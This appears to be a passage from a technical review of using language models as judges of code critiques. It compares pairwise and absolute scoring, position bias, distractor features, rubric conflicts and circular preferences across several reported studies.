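The judges saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random. Some of their shared errors could therefore come from shared position bias, which swapping the order would reveal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports similar dependence among judges on a task where they assign labels instead of comparing two items. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

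### When the criteria conflict

Critique A finds the "/safedir" hole but adds a false claim, and critique B does neither. If the form asks the judge to reward both finding serious bugs and avoiding false claims, without saying which matters more, it doesn't determine a winner. Let *w* be the weight on finding bugs and 1 − *w* the weight on avoiding false claims. A's lead is then

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

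so A wins if *w* is above 0.5 and B wins if it is below. A judge may choose A in both orders, but this shows only that it weighted the criteria the same way twice.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested how judges handle such conflicts. They built pairs of short answers to simple tasks and told each judge which answer was better on each of five criteria, so it didn't have to assess the answers itself. The judge could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise it had to report that the answers were equal or that the criteria didn't decide between them. The instructions explicitly banned choosing the answer that won on more criteria.

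Six open models, with extended reasoning absent or turned off, handled every pair without a conflict correctly. On 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner 9% to 81% of the time. Each model named the same winner in both orders of the two answers on only 0% to 13% of the conflicts, a total of 577 cases across the six models. In another 2,507 cases, a model named a winner in only one order or named different winners in the two orders. A consistency filter would therefore have removed about four-fifths of the cases in which a model named a winner at least once.

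All 577 consistent verdicts favored the answer that was better on more criteria, although the instructions banned that rule and supported none of these verdicts. When each answer was better on the same number of criteria, no model chose the same winner twice.

If a judge counts criteria in this way, whoever writes the form could decide the verdict by accident. A and B are tied on the two criteria above. Adding "explains how an attacker could exploit the code" would put A ahead two to one, while adding "every remark is easy to confirm" instead would put B ahead by the same margin. Either form produces a majority without its author having decided how to weigh a false claim against a missed security hole, and swapping the critiques wouldn't change the result.

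Turning reasoning on mostly prevents this mistake when the rule is clear. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning on, two of them from the original six, and again told them which item was better on each criterion. The models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such errors on 400 presentations of conflicting answers when it had to assess the text itself. But when the researchers left out the rule for resolving conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the tradeoff it had made.

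A clear rule doesn't settle disagreements about how answers compare on each criterion. On real chatbot answers where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, despite having the strict rule. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to its own assessment, which rated one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion. A judge of critiques could make the same mistake if it missed A's false claim. It would then find no conflict and choose A in both orders.

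Pan and colleagues recommend naming a winner only when the same critique wins under every weighting the instructions allow, and otherwise stating the extra assumption needed to choose. If the form gave finding serious bugs a weight of at least 0.6, A would lead by at least 0.2 under every permitted weighting. If it allowed any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, A's lead could range from −0.4 to 0.4, and the judge should report that the form's instructions aren't enough to choose between the critiques.

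## Pairwise against absolute judging

A judge that scores critiques one at a time can't favour one for being shown first. But it may give both critiques 5 out of 7, which doesn't show which is better. The choice between pairwise and absolute scoring depends on whether the judge mainly needs to tell close critiques apart, resist irrelevant features such as a confident tone, or produce a ranking without contradictions.

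The studies below compare pairwise and absolute judging of answers, so they are indirect evidence about judging critiques. In *The Critique of Critique*, GPT-4 judged critiques in both formats, but the gold standard was an F1 score rather than a human judgment of which critique was better.

### Telling close items apart

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score about 67% of the time.

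GPT-5's scores correlated with the dataset's reference labels at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. A judge can look accurate overall by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to one prompt. Scores for critiques could mislead in the same way, because some programs are easier to critique than others.

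Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with ties allowed:

| Measure | Scoring separately | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when it named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right overall, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Scoring left 3,662 pairs tied even though the reference labels favoured one answer. Comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for answers that were close to each other to 94.1% for those that were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its scores didn't show. The overall figures in the table are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

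Pairwise judging seems to do more than break ties. On 500 prompts, Landesberg also averaged five scores for each answer. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Comparison did worse than scoring when the judge had to find the best of four answers by comparing all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible gain by comparison and 26.2% by scoring. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and the 40 prompts can hardly be typical, since GPT-5 achieved only 21.0% by scoring on the full benchmark. Still, Landesberg's evidence for comparison is much stronger for choosing between two items than among several.

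The advantage of pairwise judging for two items could well carry over to critiques. Two critiques of the same program often report the same main bug, so a judge scoring them separately would probably give them similar scores. Seeing them together could draw the judge's attention to a fault that only one mentions.

### How reliably one judge can rank critics

A team that wants to rank critics needs a judge whose ranking another judge would reproduce. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measures this for language models that answer questions. The measure divides the variation in their results into four parts:

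- σ_s² comes from differences between models that the judges agree on.
- σ_si² comes from particular questions suiting particular models.
- σ_sj² comes from particular judges favouring particular models.
- σ_r² covers everything else, including chance.

With n_i questions, n_j judges and one run of each judgment,

error variance = σ_si² / n_i + σ_sj² / n_j + σ_r² / (n_i × n_j)

reliability = σ_s² / (σ_s² + error variance)

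A reliability of 1 means that the measurement contains no error of these kinds. Adding questions shrinks every part of the error except σ_sj² / n_j. If a judge favours terse critics on every program, testing more programs won't average that out. With a single judge, reliability therefore has a ceiling of σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²). If σ_s² is 1 and σ_sj² is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.8. A second judge halves this error and raises the ceiling to 1 / 1.125, or 0.89.

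Nine judges, including a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5. The single-judge ceiling was 0.600 for the full panel and 0.798 for its six current models. In the pairwise test, four judges compared each of 12 models with GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, in both orders, and the ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000).

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. On three other sets of questions, scoring by the six current judges reached ceilings of 0.829 to 0.929. The pairwise test also used fewer judges and models, and only 11 of the models had complete enough data for the main estimate. When Anand left out the models from 2023, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order, and the interval for the lower figure extended down to 0.824. Anand's argument that even this lower limit is above every ceiling for scoring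 holds for the nine-judge panel on all four sets of questions, but the six current judges exceeded the limit on every set except MT-Bench.

Scoring also improved with MT-Bench's own form, which uses a scale of 1 to 10 and gives the judge reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matching questions, this form raised the ceiling for scoring from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions from 18 to 3. Giving the judge a reference bug might similarly improve the scoring of critiques.

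Pairwise comparison introduced an error that absolute scoring doesn't have. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers, and the median was 7.0 points, so the order effect was 1.23 times as large as the typical difference researchers were trying to detect. The effect varied by model and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it. The ceiling of 0.986 applies only when each pair appears in both orders.

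High reliability also doesn't mean that the ranking is right, because judges that all favour long answers will agree with one another. Comparing critiques may not produce such strong agreement, because OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better even when they rated them side by side. The contractors were people rather than models, but their disagreement is at least direct evidence about critiques.

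### Comparing and scoring code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as judges in both formats, using pairs of programs in which only one was correct. In the absolute format, the judge scored each program from 1 to 5, and the higher score won. In the pairwise format, the judge had to name a winner, and the researchers averaged its accuracy over both presentation orders. The table shows four of the ten judges. Ties count as half right in the fourth column.

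| Judge | Scoring: right | Scoring: tied | Scoring: right, with ties as half | Comparison: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.9% |

Pairwise comparison was more accurate than separate scoring for all ten judges, even when tied scores count as half right. A judge that misses the fault in the incorrect program will presumably give both programs a high score, but a forced choice makes it look for a reason to prefer one. When QwQ-32B gave the two programs different scores, the correct one scored higher 86% of the time, though these were probably the easier pairs. Some judges' pairwise accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second.

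*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion and recommended scoring. The judges compared 150 pairs for each of three software tasks, in both orders and with ties allowed. The most accurate method for code translation, which had GPT-4o judge items in batches, matched the human verdict on 65.3% of pairs, but the paper reports that it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 21.3%. GPT-4o with a plain prompt had 57.3% accuracy and 13.3% consistency.

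These figures can't all be right as the paper describes them. If the verdict on a pair changes after a swap, at most one of the two verdicts can match the human one. When a share *a* of pairs keep their verdict, accuracy over both orders therefore can't exceed

a + (1 − a) / 2

With *a* at 21.3%, the limit is 60.7%, below the reported 65.3%. The researchers may have counted a judge as agreeing with itself when it chose the same slot both times. That would make low agreement a good sign and explain why Llama 2, whose accuracy was barely above chance, had the highest agreement on translation, at 78.7%. The study is therefore weak evidence that order affects judges of code so badly. It also doesn't show which format was more accurate, because it reports how well the separate scores correlated with human scores instead of how often the better item got the higher score.

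Wang and colleagues' third task, summarising code, is the most like critiquing, because the judge has to assess a text about a program. The judges did badly in both formats. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.26 at most, while a simple measure of word overlap with a reference summary reached 0.47. In the comparisons, the best judge was right 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In one example, GPT-4o gave full marks to a long step-by-step description that people had rated 2.75 out of 5. The judges seem to have scored detail more highly than people did, and changing the format wouldn't fix that. A judge of critiques could make the same mistake if its instructions don't specify how much detail a programmer needs.

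### Distractor features

A more sensitive judge may also be easier to mislead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with *distractor features*, which make an answer more appealing without making it better on the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. They had a model rewrite answers to sound more assertive, to be longer and more complex, or to be more polite and agreeable, and told it not to change any factual claims, even wrong ones.

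The main test had three steps:

1. A judge chose between two answers to an MT-Bench question.
2. The model added a distractor feature to the losing answer.
3. The judge chose again.

The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and 9% when it scored them separately. The three features had similar effects. All four judges showed the same pattern, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both orders in the pairwise format, so these flips are in addition to the position effects that swapping the answers would reveal.

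Some of the rewrites may have improved the answers, since MT-Bench questions are open-ended and clear, confident writing can make an answer better. That can't easily explain the difference between the formats, because both were tested on the same rewrites. A more serious problem is that separate scoring might resist distractors only because it is insensitive to any difference between answers. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, with a distractor feature in one answer of each pair. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of the pairs. When the judges compared the answers directly, they called only 2% to 7% of the pairs ties, even though the prompt allowed ties. Ties were correct here, but a judge that gave nearly every answer the same score would also have done well.

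In a further experiment, each pair had one answer that followed three formatting instructions and another that broke one, two or all three. Pairwise comparison and absolute scoring both usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparison, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. It hardly changed the accuracy of scoring, which could therefore detect real faults largely regardless of tone.

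Developers could exploit this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the Elo scores. The models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking but less in the ranking based on separate scores. A critic trained on pairwise verdicts could likewise learn to state every suspicion as a certainty, even if no one intended it.

### The comparative trap

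In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that pairwise judging helped on ordinary answers but hurt on misleading ones. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, and the misleading ones came from LLMBar's adversarial set, in which the worse answer looks impressive but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows how often four judges agreed with the human label. The last column for each set gives the results of PREPAIR, the researchers' proposed remedy.

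| Judge | Ordinary: scoring | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: PREPAIR | Misleading: scoring | Misleading: comparison | Misleading: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

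A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with pairwise than with absolute judging on both sets. The drop from comparing misleading answers was smallest for GPT-4o, at about two percentage points, so it may be even smaller in newer models.

The researchers also scored the two sets differently. For the misleading answers, they weighted each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it, which produces fine gradations and few ties. They used the plain scores for the ordinary answers, so frequent ties may explain part of scoring's poor results there.

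Jeong and colleagues illustrate the trap in pairwise judging with an interviewer choosing between two candidates for a research engineering job. One speaks more fluently, and the other may have stronger technical skills. Comparing them side by side, the interviewer might choose the more fluent candidate because the difference in fluency is easy to see. Fluency would be less prominent if the interviewer assessed each candidate alone against the job's requirements. The researchers cite psychological studies in which people comparing complicated options relied on a few superficial features.

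They also had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the fault in the answer it then chose, but gave it too little weight. This fits the proposed explanation, but it doesn't show that the comparison caused the mistake, since a judge scoring one answer on its own could also describe a fault and still score the answer too high.

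PREPAIR has the judge analyse each item separately before it compares them. For critiques A and B of the "/safedir" function, it would work like this:

1. The judge sees the function and critique A, and writes a short assessment. It might note that A finds a serious hole but is wrong about the crash.
2. In a separate call, the judge sees the function and critique B. It might note that both remarks are true but unimportant.
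3. The judge sees both critiques and both assessments, and chooses the better critique.

On the misleading answers, PREPAIR was more accurate than ordinary comparison for every judge in the table. Assessing each answer in a separate call helped most of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 54.2% with PREPAIR, but 37.6% when it wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way. PREPAIR didn't improve on scoring each answer on its own for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so a strong judge that mainly has to resist misleading answers may do best without any comparison. PREPAIR needs one extra call for each item, and the assessments can be reused in later comparisons.

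The same problem probably affects critiques. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people chose critiques for their thorough analysis even though the suggestions were often vague. But scoring critiques separately might help less than it did with LLMBar, where the judge could find the fault by checking an answer against its instructions. To find A's false claim, a judge has to work out what the function does when a file is missing, and if it doesn't, it will believe the claim whether it scores the critiques separately or compares them.

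Separate assessment can also hide an omission. A judge that sees only critique B may miss the hole in the function and call B accurate and complete. It would learn about the hole when it reads A in step 3. This is one reason to finish with a comparison when the items are critiques.

### Circular preferences

A judge has a *circular preference* if it prefers critique X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Separate scores can't produce this, because if X scores higher than Y and Y scores higher than Z, then X must score higher than Z.

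Circular preferences can arise by chance, since Yagubyan's judges sometimes changed their verdicts when nothing in the prompt had changed. They can also result from a fixed rule. Suppose three critiques rank as follows:

| Critique | Serious bugs found | Accuracy of claims | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Y | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Z | Worst | Middle | Best |

A judge that picks whichever critique is better on more criteria can prefer critique X to Y (on bugs and clarity), Y to Z (on bugs and accuracy) and Z to X (on accuracy and clarity). Pan and colleagues found that models often followed this rule even when the instructions banned it. Repeating the comparisons or swapping the order wouldn't remove the cycle. If the judge instead ranked the three critiques on each criterion, giving 3 points for best, 2 for middle and 1 for worst, each would total 6, and the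 tie would show that someone has to decide which criterion matters most.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens with answers. They took three models at a time and had a judge compare their answers to the same instructions. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and they averaged its probabilities. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which the judge's three preferences contradicted one another.

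| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One ahead, the other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, the third behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would give circular verdicts 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were therefore not much more coherent than random ones. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, and it contradicted itself most often when all three models were close. Each row covers only one set of three models, so the differences between rows could partly reflect which models were compared. In a smaller test by Tripathi and colleagues, the rates were 10.8% for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B.

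Preferences can also be inconsistent without being circular. Suppose a judge gives X a 73% chance of beating Y, Y a 73% chance of beating Z, and X only a 55% chance of beating Z. These preferences rank X first, Y second and Z third, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all three probabilities, because the score gap between X and Z must equal the sum of the other two gaps. Xu and colleagues found such mismatches for both judges.

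Such mismatches affect the many benchmarks that rank models by their win rates against a single baseline. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of 20 models changed with the choice of baseline. But when they averaged over all the instructions and both orders, no three models formed a circle in which each beat the next. The contradictions on single instructions were too rare to outweigh the consistent verdicts.

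Their remedy is a *round-robin* tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964, and Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, from 0.821 to 0.863. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the increase in tau means the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 17 to 13. Some of the improvement may come from having more data, since the tournament uses all 190 pairings and a single baseline uses only 19. The Bradley-Terry fit spreads the effect of contradictions over many opponents but doesn't remove the contradictions themselves.

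To use fewer calls, Xu and colleagues also propose a method called SWIM for adding a new model to an existing ranking. SWIM compares the new model with one near the middle, then with others higher or lower depending on its estimated strength, until its place is clear. In a ranking of 20 models, this takes 5 pairings instead of 19.

Circular preferences don't matter when a programmer has only two critiques to choose from. They matter more for systems such as Meta-Rewarding, which compares 11 judgments of one response and trains on the best and the worst. They should have less effect on a ranking of critics over hundreds of programs, because contradictions on single programs would probably average out, as they did for Xu and colleagues' models.

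### Why sensitivity and distraction go together

Most of these results make sense if comparing two items amplifies small differences between them, relevant or not. Suppose a judge's impression of critique A is 5.2 and its impression of critique B is 4.9. If it scores them in whole numbers, both get 5, while a comparison correctly favours A. Now suppose someone rewrites B in a more confident tone, which raises the judge's impression of it to 5.3. The scores still tie, but the comparison now favours B.

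Rounding can therefore hide an irrelevant difference as well as a real one. It can also hide a contradiction. When three critiques are very close, separate scores will often tie, but a judge that compares them in pairs will usually pick a winner each time. If it picks on slight grounds, it can easily prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

However, rounding can't be the whole explanation, because Jeong and colleagues used finely graded scores for the misleading answers and scoring still did better than comparison. Seeing two items together seems to change which features the judge pays attention to, as their interview example suggests.

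This suggests that comparison should work best when the most noticeable differences between two critiques are also the most important ones. Two critiques from the same critic usually have a similar length and tone, so a judge may have little to compare except the bugs they report. A terse human critique and a long, polished model critique differ noticeably in style, whatever bugs they report. Style is therefore more likely to distort comparisons of human and model critics, such as those behind CriticGPT's win rates, than comparisons of two versions of one critic.

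### Choosing a format

| Purpose | Suitable format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to show a critique to a programmer | Absolute score with a minimum standard | A comparison can have a winner even if both critiques are bad |
| Checking whether a critique finds a reference bug | A yes-or-no question about each critique | The other critique has no bearing on the answer |
| Choosing between two critiques in a similar style | Comparison in both orders | Separate scores would often tie |
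| Choosing between critiques in very different styles | Separate assessments, then a comparison | Style could sway a direct comparison |
| Ranking several critics | Comparisons with several opponents, with the order balanced | The ranking doesn't depend on one baseline |
| Training a critic | Comparisons, with separate checks of the facts | The critic will learn any style that the judge rewards |

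These recommendations rest mostly on experiments in judging answers, so anyone judging critiques should first try both formats on a sample that experts have rated. The sample should include pairs of critiques of the same program, because a judge can agree well with experts across different programs and still choose poorly between critiques of the same one. It should also include some critiques that sound better than they are.

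Combining the formats can save calls as well as reduce errors. Suppose a critic writes ten critiques of one program. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 calls. Scoring all ten takes 10 calls, and if three tie for first place, comparing each pair of those in both orders takes 6 more. A coarse score can eliminate the best critique before the comparisons begin, so it is safer to keep every critique that scores within a point or so of the top.

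Another approach is to use each format for different questions, as OpenAI's form did by asking about known and fake bugs separately from relative quality. A team preparing training data could go further and reject any pair in which the preferred critique misses the known bug and the other finds it. The comparison would then decide only between critiques that do equally well on the factual check.

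Comparison can also help when judging individual criteria, as it did in CriterAlign. A judge of critiques could compare how clearly A and B explain the faults they report, but check each claim against the code.

When a team can use both formats, it is worth having a person review the cases where they disagree. If separate scores put critique A two points ahead but a comparison favours B in both orders, the comparison may have revealed something in B that the scoring missed, or B's style may have swayed the judge. A programmer can find out which by reading the two critiques and running the function on "/safedir_old/passwords.txt".
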